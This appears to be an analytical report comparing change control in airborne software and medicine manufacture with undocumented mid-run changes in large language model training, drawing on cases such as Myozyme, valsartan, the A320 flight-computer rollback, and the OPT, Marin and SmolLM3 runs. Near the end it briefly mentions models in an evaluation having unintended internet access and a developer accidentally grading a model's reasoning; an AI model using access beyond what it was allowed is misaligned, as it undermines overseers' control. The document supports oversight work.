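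Biological medicines are made by living cells, and they are harder to test because their molecules are often too large and complicated for laboratory tests to describe completely. The FDA says special attention to operating limits and monitoring during production is essential when a manufacturer cannot readily measure an attribute, such as whether it has removed all viruses, or when tests cannot describe the product in detail and nobody can identify well-defined quality attributes. The manufacturer puts these additional controls in the master record.

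The European Commission takes a similar view in its advice on unexpected deviations. A qualified person may consider certifying a batch after such a deviation if the batch meets its registered specifications. For a biological medicine, however, the assessment must consider that any deviation from the approved process can unexpectedly affect safety or efficacy. Passing the tests is weaker evidence that the batch is safe and effective when the tests could miss such an effect.

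A trained AI model is more like a biological medicine than a tablet in that tests reveal only part of what it will do. But makers of biological medicines rely on specifications, repeated batches and clinical trials as well as the manufacturing process.

### The two versions of Myozyme

Myozyme shows how much a process change can matter for such a product. The American company Genzyme developed the drug to treat Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder that makes muscles degenerate. The drug supplies an enzyme that Genzyme produces in tanks called bioreactors.

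In April 2006, the FDA approved Myozyme made in a 160-litre bioreactor. According to Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up*, Genzyme could not meet demand at that size and asked for approval to use 2,000-litre batches. The company's data showed differences in the carbohydrates that are attached to the enzyme and help muscle tissue absorb it. In 2008, the FDA decided that the material from the larger bioreactor was a new drug that needed its own clinical trial data.

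European regulators had approved the 2,000-litre version in the spring of 2006, and Genzyme pointed out that hundreds of patients around the world were already taking it. American and European authorities had the same technical guidelines for comparing products after a process change. Lincoln Tsang, who chaired a regulatory committee at the UK BioIndustry Association, told Chemistry World that outcomes could still differ, even within one agency, because each assessment depends on a judgement of the data.

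The case often serves as an example of scale changing a product, but scale may not have been the only cause. BioCentury's *A liter dissimilar* (2008) describes the two versions as coming from different facilities, so other aspects of production may have differed. Genzyme could measure the carbohydrate difference, but it was hard to know how that difference would affect patients, and the FDA wanted clinical evidence to find out.

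This caution contributed to a delay in approving the 2,000-litre product. AMDA's *Myozyme 2000 L Supply Update* (2009) shows that in January 2009, American patients under 18 were still receiving the 160-litre product, while others received the 2,000-litre version through a temporary access programme. Genzyme had expected approval by the end of 2008, but the FDA then sent a letter listing issues the company still had to resolve. BioPharm International's *Genzyme's Scale Issues Lumizyme Still Not Resolved* reports that these issues included problems raised in a separate warning letter, so the carbohydrate difference was not the only reason for the delay.

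Genzyme eventually won American approval for a version made in a 4,000-litre bioreactor, under the name Lumizyme. Pharmaceutical Processing World reports that the FDA later reviewed biochemical and clinical data and concluded that Lumizyme was comparable to the original Myozyme, which was made in a 160-litre bioreactor. This shows that a larger bioreactor need not produce a meaningfully different medicine, and that the FDA was willing to accept a larger one once it had evidence about the product as well as the process. It does not show that the agency was wrong about the 2,000-litre product, which was a different version.

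## How do the two systems allow change without losing control?

Airborne software and medicines both change after a regulator has approved them. In both systems, the maker works out what a change could affect, repeats the checks it may have invalidated, and, if the risk is high enough, asks the regulator's permission first. Both can fail if the maker overlooks an effect of the change, because the maker then won't know to check for it.

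### Correcting the cockpit alert

The alert in the earlier example appears when an airliner's two angle-of-attack readings have differed by more than ten degrees for ten seconds. In a hypothetical case, the supplier has delivered the alert and an airline complains that it keeps appearing in turbulence, although both vanes are fine. The engineers find that the timer pauses when the readings agree again instead of resetting to zero, so several gusts of two or three seconds each can add up to ten seconds.

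An engineer writes a problem report that describes the fault, identifies the configuration items involved and records what the supplier does about it. The report stays open until somebody approves its closure. Under DO-178C, it should include enough detail to judge the possible effect on safety, a provision that the FAA's *differences tool* lists as new since the previous edition. Engineers also write problem reports when someone has not followed the plans, even if the software works.

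The supplier can leave some known faults unfixed at certification, but its final summary for the authority must describe each open problem, any limits on how the aircraft can use the software, and the reasons for leaving the fault in place. An older FAA order told the agency's engineers to check that companies had set criteria for deferring problems. It also called for each supplier to use a single reporting system, so that no problems stayed hidden from the company applying for approval. When the FAA replaced that order in 2018, it kept only the chapters on software reviews and conformity inspections. It deleted the rest, including those on software changes and problem reports, because newer circulars covered their topics or the agency had dropped those topics. The older order still gives more detail than those circulars on how to handle a software change.

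At a change review, the reviewers then decide whether to correct the timer. They pass the proposal to the system and safety engineers, and DO-178C requires the software engineers to assess any response. The safety engineers might object that a faulty vane can also disagree in short bursts, and that resetting the timer each time would hide the fault. The supplier would then need a different correction, such as a timer that counts down gradually.

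### Finding out what a change affects

If the reviewers accept the correction, the supplier carries out a change impact analysis, a study of what the change affects and what the engineers must check again. According to the FAA's circular on best practices, the analysis identifies the released baseline for the new version, then lists the problem reports that version will resolve and any functions it will add. It covers changes to tools, hardware and configuration data as well as to requirements and code. It should also cover unedited items that the change affects.

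The timer routine might also serve a separate alert for disagreement between airspeed readings, so editing it would change both alerts. The trace links connect the routine to the airspeed requirement and its tests, so the engineers know to rerun those tests.

Tracing is less helpful when two parts of a program affect each other through a shared resource such as memory or processor time. The FAA's older order therefore listed separate analyses of memory, timing, and the flow of data and control through the program. It also gave rough thresholds for changes that could harm safety, such as those that left less than 5% of memory or 10% of processing time spare, or that altered the links between components enough to require redoing more than half of the coverage analysis.

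### Repeating the work

DO-178C requires developers to trace a change to its origin and repeat the work from the first step whose results it affects. The supplier's high-level requirement for ten seconds of disagreement was correct, but the low-level requirement for the timer was wrong, so the engineers correct that requirement, then the code, and rebuild the program. They add a test with several short disagreements and rerun the existing tests that the analysis identified.

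Editing only the code would be quicker, but the requirement would still describe a timer that pauses, and the next programmer might follow the requirement and put the fault back.

The corrected files receive new identifiers and, together with the unchanged files, form a derivative baseline that can be traced to its parent. If 6 of 400 items have changed, a reviewer can concentrate on those 6 and on whatever the analysis found that they affect. Repeating the work is fairly cheap for a timer but would be extremely expensive for a large training run.

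Engineers can still experiment freely. DO-178C requires them to record, approve and track only the changes that go into a derivative baseline, and the FAA tells its engineers that temporary and exploratory baselines are outside the standard's scope. The supplier could try five timer designs and apply these controls only to the one it uses.

Software can also need new checks when no file has changed. In the FAA's example, an air data computer from a piston aircraft that flies below 14,500 feet goes into a corporate jet that flies at 50,000 feet. The old approval is no longer enough, because the original work did not consider the jet's operating conditions. Before reusing approved software on another project, companies should also check that the input range and the target computer are the same, and that no open problem report affects the part they plan to reuse.

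### Major changes, minor changes and changes by the user

US aviation rules divide changes to a type design into two classes. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. AIA (2022), the American aerospace trade association, describes three classes of major change: non-significant, significant and substantial. A substantial change is so extensive that the manufacturer has to apply for a new type certificate.

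The manufacturer proposes whether to classify a software change as major or minor. Under the FAA's older order, a manufacturer could ask the agency to approve its classification procedure and then had to follow that procedure for all software changes. The manufacturer still documented and tested minor changes, but the FAA reviewed the procedure periodically instead of overseeing each change. For a major change, the authority or its designee reviewed the plan and then the results. Equipment with a change that the manufacturer considered minor was not supposed to go on a flying aircraft until the authority or a designee agreed.

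The number of edited lines is a poor guide to a change's class. The timer correction is small, but it could be hard to classify as minor because the order listed changes to warnings and alerts among those that could harm safety.

DO-178C also lets airlines edit some software themselves, such as an electronic checklist. The developer leaves this user-modifiable software out of the product baseline, so an airline can revise the checklist without creating a new version of the approved product. The airline then becomes responsible for testing the revision and tracking versions.

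This arrangement depends on the protected boundary between the checklist and everything else. The FAA's order called for the protection to meet the highest software level of the system. The protection had to survive any change to the checklist or failure of it, and could not rely on the airline being careful. If the screen showed pilots information from the modifiable part, the system generally had to label it "advisory data only". An airline that altered the protected software or the protection itself would violate the type design, and the aircraft could lose its type certificate.

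An airline could not use this freedom to change the figures pilots use to calculate the aircraft's performance. Software that allowed such a change would lose its user-modifiable status and need approval under a new part number. The exemption therefore covers only changes that cannot reduce safety margins, whatever the user does.

### Deviations and planned changes in a tablet factory

Drug makers distinguish between departing from the instructions once and changing them. A tablet's master batch record might call for 12 to 18 minutes of mixing. If a power cut stops the mixer after nine minutes and the staff restart it an hour later, the batch has a deviation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Written procedures; deviations* (1978) requires the company to record and justify it. The staff might take extra samples to show that the drug is evenly distributed through the powder. The next batch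 follows the same instructions.

If the company's engineers conclude that 20 minutes of mixing would make better tablets, they can propose a change to the master record. The same rule requires the appropriate departments to draft, review and approve the new instructions, and the quality control unit to review and approve them. Staff who mix for 20 minutes before those approvals are deviating from the record, even if the tablets improve.

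Handling deviations separately from approved changes keeps a convenient exception from gradually becoming the new recipe. If 30 consecutive batches have the same deviation, each with its own plausible justification, the master record no longer describes how the company makes the tablet. Somebody has to notice the pattern and either restore the old practice or submit the new one for approval.

### When the FDA has to know

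Some changes require notice to the FDA as well as the quality control unit's approval. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States submits an application describing how it will make and test the product. Under section 314.70 of the drug regulations, the company must notify the FDA of each change to a condition established in the approved application, beyond any variation the application already allows. For example, if the application allows a mixing time of 12 to 18 minutes, a mixing time of 17 minutes needs no notice. The section sorts other changes by their potential to harm the drug's quality in ways that matter for safety or effectiveness.

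| Reporting category | Potential for harm | When the company can sell the changed product | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval supplement | Substantial | After the FDA approves the change | A new way of making the active ingredient that may alter its impurities |
| Changes being effected in 30 days | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the supplement, unless it objects | A new container that does not affect the drug's quality |
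| Changes being effected | Moderate | As soon as the FDA receives the supplement | An additional test that gives more assurance of quality |
| Annual report | Minimal | At once, with a description in the next annual report | A replacement machine of the same design and operating principle |

The company must do its own tests to assess the effects of a manufacturing change before it distributes the product, whichever category applies. The category determines how long the company waits for the FDA. If the FDA later rejects a moderate change the company has already made, the agency can order it to stop distributing the product made with that change.

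As in aviation, the company is the first to judge which category a change belongs in. If it misjudges a serious change as minimal, it may sell the product for months before the FDA reads about the change in the annual report.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

These categories can discourage improvements, especially for a medicine sold in dozens of countries, each with its own procedure and timetable. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the industry, addressed the problem in its Q12 guideline of November 2019.

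Q12 uses the term "established conditions" for the parts of an application that are legally binding and necessary to assure quality. A company must report changes to these conditions to the regulator, but it can change the rest under its own quality system. For the tablet, the mixing time might be an established condition, while the layout of the mixing room might not.

A company that understands its process well can propose fewer or broader established conditions. It may even be able to commit to a result instead of a setting. For example, if an instrument inside the mixer continuously measures how evenly the drug is distributed, the company could commit to a level of uniformity and let the mixing time vary. It has this freedom only because it can measure the quality it cares about.

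Q12 also describes the pre-approved change protocol, which it calls a post-approval change management protocol. The company first describes a future change, the studies it will carry out and the results it will accept, and the regulator approves this plan. The company then makes the change and does the studies. If the results meet the agreed criteria, it can use a quicker reporting category than the change would otherwise need; otherwise, it has to use the ordinary procedure.

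A tablet maker planning to open a second factory could use such a protocol. It might promise to make three batches there, compare how quickly the tablets from the two factories dissolve, and check that the new ones last as long on the shelf. The regulator would debate the criteria before anyone had seen the results, so the company could not adjust the criteria to suit the new tablets. But the plan would not cover a large, unexpected change, such as having to reorder the manufacturing steps.

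Section 314.70 already allowed protocols of this kind, and the FDA now accepts similar change plans for medical devices that use AI. These protocols and plans all require the company to anticipate the type of change and specify what would count as success.

### How the two systems compare

| Question | Airborne software | Medicines in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a change inside the company? | The people named in the supplier's change procedure | The relevant departments and the quality control unit |
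| What triggers outside approval? | A major change to the type design, while a minor one needs agreement on its classification or on the procedure for classifying it | A change to the approved application with substantial potential for harm, while lesser changes need only notice |
| What must the company repeat? | Every step from the point the change affects, and the tests of anything else it affects | Studies of the change's effect on the product, sometimes including new qualification batches or clinical trials |
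| What happens to product already made? | Aircraft can keep the old approved version unless the authority orders a replacement | Batches that met the old requirements can stay on sale unless a safety problem leads to a recall |

The two systems differ most in how they decide which checks to repeat after a change. Software engineers can follow links from an edited requirement to the code and tests that depend on it. Chemists have no such links for a tablet, and changing one solvent may affect the product in a way nobody anticipated. Drug companies therefore compare the old product with the new one, as Genzyme had to do when it moved Myozyme to a larger bioreactor. That comparison covers only the properties the company decides to measure.

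Faults in released product are also harder to correct in medicine. An airline can replace a faulty program on every aircraft it owns, but a drug company can recall only the tablets that patients have not yet taken.

### Valsartan and the missing test

Valsartan is a common medicine for high blood pressure and heart failure. In November 2011, the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical approved a change to how it made the active ingredient. According to a warning letter the FDA sent the company on 29 November 2018, the aim was to improve the process, increase the yield and reduce costs. The new process used a solvent called dimethylformamide.

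This solvent can break down into a small amount of dimethylamine. Later in the process, the company added nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent. Under acidic conditions, nitrite and dimethylamine react to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen.

None of the release tests measured NDMA, so contaminated batches could meet every specification. Repeating the process would not have exposed the problem either, because process validation tests for consistent results, and this process could produce the contaminant consistently while every measured property looked normal.

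A customer complaint, rather than the company's routine checks, led to the discovery. On 6 June 2018, more than six years after the change, the customer reported an unexplained signal in a test for leftover solvents, which turned out to be NDMA. European regulators announced a recall on 5 July, and the FDA announced a US recall on 13 July. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the affected batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer among them over their lifetimes. It advised patients to keep taking the medicine until they had a replacement, because stopping suddenly could be more dangerous.

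In its warning letter, the FDA criticised the company for making the original change without considering whether the solvent's breakdown products could form toxic impurities or assessing whether it needed new tests to detect unexpected ones. The company replied that predicting NDMA would have gone beyond normal industry practice. The FDA disagreed and held the company responsible for the quality of its drugs.

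The company's defence had some basis. In August 2018, the FDA had acknowledged that before the investigation, neither regulators nor the industry fully understood how NDMA could form in this process. It added that an inspection would probably not have found the problem, because manufacturers were not testing for NDMA and had no records that would reveal it. Section 314.70 puts a change that may alter a drug's impurities in the highest reporting category, but a reviewer who does not think of a particular impurity will not ask for a test for it. Having more people sign the same assessment would not have helped, but a better assessment in 2011 might have caught the risk, since the chemistry was known.

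Once investigators knew what to look for, the record of the change did help them connect the impurity with the solvent and look for similar chemistry elsewhere. By the end of 2018, regulators had found related impurities in other blood-pressure medicines, including losartan and irbesartan.

But the record could also mislead investigators. Zhejiang Huahai concluded that NDMA affected only valsartan made with the new solvent, dimethylformamide. The FDA then found NDMA in batches the company had made by a different process, without that solvent. It criticised the company for not examining all the materials used in production. Recalling only the batches made after the recorded change would have left some contaminated medicine on sale.

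### Returning the A320 to an earlier version

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus's preliminary investigation pointed to one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers, which turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed.

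On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that cited a malfunction of the computer as a possible contributing factor. EASA warned that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The directive took effect the next day and required operators to replace or modify computers of the affected standard, ELAC B L104, before the next flight, with a limited exception for flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. The acceptable replacement was an earlier standard, L103+.

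About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. On most of them, technicians could load the earlier software in a few hours, although some needed different hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

To move this quickly, airlines needed records of which version each aircraft was running, and EASA, Airbus and every maintenance crew had to mean exactly the same thing by L104 and L103+. Somebody also had to have an intact copy of L103+, instructions for loading it, and evidence that it was compatible with the computers. Because L103+ was already approved and had been used in service, Airbus did not have to write and test a new program while the fleet stayed on the ground.

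The directive let operators remove the suspect version, L104, before investigators had established the full cause. This could work only if the earlier version, L103+, did not have the same weakness. Operators also lost any improvements in L104, at least until Airbus could supply a corrected version.

L104 had been certified, so the controls on software changes had not kept a vulnerable version out of service. The A320 case is therefore good evidence that identifying and archiving old versions is useful, but much weaker evidence that a change impact analysis will find every fault. Valsartan's manufacturers could also go back to an older process, but doing so could not repair the tablets they had already sold.

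## What changes during a real training run?

The cockpit alert, the tablets and the A320's flight computers all changed after someone had approved a finished version. AI developers often change their plans while a model is still being trained. Published accounts of training runs describe engineers restarting from old checkpoints, skipping data, adding new datasets and, in one case, altering the model's architecture about 40% of the way through.

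These changes fall into three groups:

- **Planned changes** are part of the recipe from the start, such as a switch to better data at a set point.
- **Contingencies** are events that the developer can expect without knowing when they will happen, such as a restart after a computer fails.
- **Reactive decisions** depend on what the half-trained model turns out to do.

A declared training process can describe planned changes exactly and contingencies as rules, but not reactive decisions in advance, because they depend on information nobody has yet.

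Each training step adjusts the weights once, using one batch of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts that text, so engineers want it to fall. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

### Planned changes

Meta's engineers trained Llama 3 with small batches early on for stability and larger ones later for efficiency. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they doubled the batch size for the largest version from 4 million tokens to 8 million after training on 252 million tokens, and doubled it again after 2.87 trillion. An auditor with the run's settings could easily check both changes against a declaration.

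Even a scheduled change can disrupt training. When the batch size goes up, the learning rate usually goes up too, but for a few steps the optimizer (the method that works out each adjustment to the model) still relies on an average from the old, smaller batches. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, explains that the adjustments are briefly too large and the loss jumps.

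The plan for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had three stages before fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and reasoning, and finally 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents. The developers built tests to support their decisions during the first two stages, which suggests they did not expect to settle every choice beforehand.

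Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, did something similar with SmolLM3, a small model that it trained on 11 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says the team planned from the start to add two better datasets, one of mathematics and one of code, in the second stage. But to choose the mixtures for the later stages, the team took a checkpoint from the main run at around 7 trillion tokens and trained copies of it on different data. A declaration written at launch could have included the second stage and those two datasets, but not the full recipe.

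### Restarts and other contingencies

Large runs use hundreds or thousands of processors for weeks, so some of them will fail. Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that it released in 2022, on 992 processors. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures in two months and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. The run was active for only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time, according to *OPT-175B*, a web page about the project.

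A restart after a hardware failure does not have to change the recipe, because training can continue from the last checkpoint with the same settings. But when the loss rose and kept rising, as it sometimes did, the OPT engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. Their plan had been to raise it over the first 2,000 steps and then reduce it steadily. They chose checkpoints at which two internal indicators looked healthy, so each of these restarts involved some judgement. They also tightened a limit on the size of the adjustments to the model early in training, and tried a simpler optimizer but abandoned it when progress stalled.

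Google's engineers had a more mechanical procedure for PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model from 2022. The loss spiked, or jumped suddenly, roughly 20 times during training. According to *COPUS*, the engineers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it. Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, gives much the same account in unofficial notes on a talk by Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led the training, but says the engineers skipped a few batches each time. Either way, the finished model had not learned from all the data in the planned sequence.

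The skipped data may not have been bad. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state, so a batch that causes a spike at one point may be harmless later. In Ling's training, when the system detected a spike, it canceled that adjustment and put the data back into later batches at random. A developer could write such a rule into a declaration, including its trigger threshold, and an auditor could check each use in the log.

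Loss spikes are common but not inevitable, even in very large runs. Meta saw few of them while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene to bring the loss back under control.

Developers also change a run when their circumstances change. Marin, an open project that publishes its experiments as it goes, started training an 8-billion-weight model without knowing the best recipe and planned to adapt during the run. Marin's retrospective divides the run into five phases, none of which the team had planned.

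| Phase | Trillions of tokens | Main changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 0 to 2.7 | Starting recipe | Best public dataset at the time |
| Ocelot | 2.7 to 3.78 | Batches three times larger, higher learning rate | Access to a larger group of processors |
| Jellyfish | 3.78 to 4.78 | Falling learning rate, more high-quality data | The main dataset was running out |
| Phoenix | 4.78 to 11.1 | Learning rate back up, new main dataset | More time available than expected |
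| Starling | 11.1 to 12.75 | Learning rate down again, further new datasets | Time was running out |

A developer can foresee that it might get more processors or run short of data, but it may not be able to say what it will do then, because the replacement dataset might not exist yet. Some of the data in Marin's last phase was released, or made by the team itself, after the first cooldown (a final period of training at a falling learning rate). If a developer declared only that it would "switch to suitable data if necessary", an auditor would learn very little.

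### Decisions that depend on the half-trained model

While training SmolLM2, the predecessor of SmolLM3, Hugging Face found that the model was behind its targets in mathematics and code. The team created two datasets and added them to the run. Nobody could have listed these datasets at the start, and the team might not have made them if the model had done better.

Meta's engineers also adjusted Llama 3's data during pretraining. They raised the share of non-English text, used more mathematics, added recent web pages towards the end, and cut back on data they had since found to be lower quality. The paragraph on these changes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the reasons for them, but not the dates, the amounts, or who made the decisions.

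Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-weight model is much more detailed. The team used almost the same recipe as for the 8-billion-weight model, but the loss had many more spikes. At first the engineers tolerated them, because the model recovered quickly and, according to Marin's separate report on the spikes, was doing far better than their other models for the same amount of computation. They then tried one remedy after another:

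- At about step 56,400, they tightened a limit on the gradient, the signal that tells the optimizer how to change the weights.
- At about step 72,200, they began to limit the adjustments themselves, after noticing that unusually large ones came just before the spikes.
- They also told the program to skip any adjustment more than two standard deviations above the recent average.
- At step 80,000, when the spikes had become unmanageable, they rebuilt the optimizer's records from an earlier checkpoint, and separately tried a different optimizer. Both attempts failed after a short time.

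Finally, the team changed the architecture. They moved the weights from step 80,000 into a slightly different model with QK-Norm, which keeps certain internal values from growing too large. The loss rose at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and had no more spikes. The team had considered using QK-Norm from the start but decided against it, partly because the 8-billion-weight model and a trial run with 70 billion weights had both been stable without it. The model they were training was between those two in size but was not stable without QK-Norm.

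The team added the rule for skipping adjustments after seeing the spikes, so this was a reactive decision. The rule could have been a contingency if the team had adopted it and its threshold before training. An auditor therefore cannot classify a change from its technical description alone, and has to know when the developer wrote the rule.

Later in the same run, the team completed a cooldown of 32,000 steps and found that the model did surprisingly badly on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. In the usual format, it scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The training data contained questions from the test in another format, which seems to have made the usual format harder for the model. Someone had already corrected the data preparation script, but the cluster still held an uncorrected copy. The engineers also found that their shuffling method could produce long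 stretches of similar text.

They went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with different mathematics data and a better shuffle. About 14,000 steps into this second attempt, they added a dataset of Python code. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, and the score on a coding test rose from 29.3% to 42.7%. The abandoned cooldown had used 1.07 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the combined total for that cooldown and the final model.

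Avionics-style configuration control could probably have caught the old copy of the data before training, because someone would have compared the version on the cluster with the approved one. It would have helped less with the spikes, which could have happened even with the right version of every file.

A validated drug process does not allow decisions like these. A tablet maker may be free to vary the mixing time, but the ingredients and the target stay the same. If the staff thought a half-finished batch looked weak and added a new ingredient, they would be making a different product. Drug companies do experiment like this during process design, but the batches they sell are made afterwards to a fixed recipe. Marin released the same model it had experimented on, and that model carries the effects of its training before the spikes, the attempted remedies, and the later changes.

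Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's training from the beginning after about 1 trillion tokens. The model's loss was still falling and its test scores were still rising, but it was doing worse than the smaller SmolLM2 had at the same stage. The team mainly suspected the code that split the model between processors, since they had tested nearly everything else. They trained a smaller model with and without the split and found that the parts were all starting from the same random numbers, when each should have had different ones. They fixed the fault before restarting, so none of the final model's weights came from the faulty run. But the decision to restart still depended on how the first model was performing, and on having an older model to compare it with.

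Some changes do not fit neatly into any of the three groups. In a forum comment, Alifatisk quotes the developers of another model, Trinity Large, as saying that a new component did so well during its development that they added it in the third phase of the main run instead of waiting for the next run. If the quotation is accurate, they made the change because of an invention rather than a fault in the model, but they could not have declared this change at the start either.

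### Who decided, and what they wrote down

The OPT team kept a logbook during training, and Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the logbook and all the team's notes on the development process. According to Teague's notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, one of the engineers, a team of five went through about ten false starts in the first month, settled most questions by debate, and had no formal process for experiments. An auditor could use the logbook to find out what the team did and when, but could not check a decision against criteria for making it.

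Marin discusses its experiments in public as they happen. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to a discussion thread and a report, often with a one-line conclusion, such as which learning-rate schedule worked best. During the 32-billion-weight run, some outsiders told the team that the spikes meant the model was doomed. The record sometimes identifies who had an idea. In the 8-billion-weight run, an engineer with the username dlwh became worried that test results were not improving, and the team doubled the length of the periods in which it lowered the learning rate.

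The retrospectives are summaries written later, and even an honest one can make a lucky guess look like a deliberate decision. Marin warns that it wrote the retrospective for the smaller model after the run and that it may contain minor inaccuracies. Hugging Face published its playbook on 30 October 2025, nearly four months after releasing the model described in *SmolLM3* (2025). The playbook mostly attributes decisions to the team as a whole. It also says that polished research reports cover what worked and leave out many of the decisions made along the way.

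A log of decisions also misses changes that nobody decided to make. Marin's engineers accidentally turned off the limit on adjustments for several thousand steps of the larger run, just before the spikes became unmanageable, and think this may have made things worse. In the smaller run, they discovered after 2.7 trillion tokens that their settings for tracking word order were those of Llama 2, an older model. To catch such mistakes, the training program itself would have to record the settings actually in use at every step.

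Marin has also begun to publish predictions. In May 2026, Liang reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team had committed to a final loss of 2.252 before launching a model with 129 billion weights. The final loss was reportedly lower than predicted. Publishing a prediction beforehand makes it harder to redefine success afterwards, but a model's loss is little help in predicting how it will behave. SmolLM3's loss curve, for example, had looked fine while the model was falling short.

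### What closed developers disclose

Far less is public about mid-run decisions at companies that keep their most capable models' weights private. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list of public training logs, had six entries in February 2024, covering runs from 2021 to 2023. None was from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The only closed model listed was BloombergGPT, a finance model of modest size, and its entry was a section of a research paper rather than a daily log. The list is old and leaves out Marin, so a closed developer may have published a log since then.

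PaLM is a partial exception, since Google kept its weights private but described the spikes and how it handled them. The system cards that frontier developers now publish with their models usually describe the training data in broad terms and focus on tests of the finished model. Developers sometimes admit to a mistake during training, such as accidentally grading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but these admissions do not show how often the recipe changed or who approved the changes.

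Public summaries of training data do not fill this gap. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin (AIAL, 2025) published one for SmolLM3 that refers to the European Commission's template for such documents. A list of datasets can show that a mathematics dataset went into a model, but not whether the developer had planned to use it or added it because a checkpoint was bad at algebra.

The open projects are an imperfect guide to what happens inside these companies. Frontier developers have more experience and can afford more trial runs, so they may need fewer emergency repairs than Marin did. But they also have more to lose by continuing with a disappointing model, and Meta changed Llama 3's data during an otherwise very stable run. Closed developers probably make reactive decisions too, but outsiders cannot count them.

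## Which parts of the two systems carry over to model training?

Most of the record-keeping in avionics and drug manufacture would suit model training, even a run as eventful as Marin's. The methods for deciding whether the finished product is acceptable are much harder to carry over. Anthropic and OpenAI both had this difficulty in 2026, when each found it had accidentally trained models in a way it meant to avoid.

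The support for carrying over the record-keeping comes from aviation. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines which DO-178C objectives a neural network could meet. It finds the configuration management objectives "technology-agnostic", so developers can apply them to any kind of data using traditional methods. An engineer can identify, freeze and archive a file without understanding its contents.

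Dmitriev and colleagues analysed the standard but did not try it on a project, and they had fairly modest systems in mind, such as a network that spots debris on a runway. They considered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, which excludes reinforcement learning. They also placed training before the software process, which receives a finished model and implements it. Their finding therefore applies most directly to a developer's files and needs some adjustment for a long training run.

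| Element | What it would be in training | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A version and fingerprint for each piece of code, prepared data, reward code and checkpoint | Whole |
| Tool and environment index | A list of the software, processors, settings and practice tasks in use | With modification |
| Derivative baselines | A family tree of checkpoints, with the changes between them | With modification |
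| Batch record | A run record that the program and the staff write during training | Whole |
| Second-person check | Another engineer's review of the reward code and of samples of its work | With modification |
| Deviation report | An explanation of each departure from the declaration | With modification |
| Independent release | Approval by someone outside the training team | Only in name, so far |

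### Files, tools and checkpoints

A developer can give each version of its training code an identifier and can fingerprint a checkpoint as easily as any other file. Data needs more care, and Dmitriev and colleagues warn that very large data sets may need special attention. A label such as "mathematics, version 3" would not have helped Marin, whose cluster still held an uncorrected copy of the data after someone fixed the script that prepared it. The identifier has to be assigned to the prepared files that the training program reads.

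Reinforcement learning complicates this because the model produces much of its own training material by attempting tasks. A developer can freeze the tasks and the reward code, the program that scores the attempts, and archive the attempts as they accumulate. If another model does the scoring, the frozen set should include that model's weights, its instructions, and a statement of which parts of each attempt it receives.

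Dmitriev and colleagues rule out treating the finished weights as a parameter data item under DO-178C, although the weights resemble one in being a separate file that changes what a program does. Their reason is that the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. A developer can therefore give the weights a part number but cannot produce the evidence that normally supports an aircraft part number.

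A supplier can use the tool and environment index to rebuild the same aircraft software executable, but the index would reproduce a training run less exactly. A training index would list the software libraries, the processors, the random seeds, and how the program split the model between processors. Hugging Face found the fault in SmolLM3 in how the model was split. Even with this record, a second run may not produce identical weights, because processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order and the rounding differences build up. The index would still help engineers find a fault or repeat a run approximately.

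In reinforcement learning, "environment" also means a practice task together with the tools the model can use and the method of scoring. These environments shape the weights, so they belong in the list of what went into the product as well as the list of equipment.

The index also has to record the actual conditions, which can differ from the ones the engineers intended. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises Anthropic over an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. The company noticed only during a large review of past work, prompted by events at OpenAI. A program that tried to connect to the internet at the start of each run could have exposed the problem, whereas an accurate copy of the evaluation's design would not have.

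Derivative baselines carry over as a record of which model came from which. Marin's weights from step 80,000 would be the parent of the model with the new architecture, and its abandoned cooldown would be a branch that ends. These links save less work than they do in avionics because training can adjust nearly every weight at every step, so a developer cannot identify an unchanged part of the model and keep its old test results.

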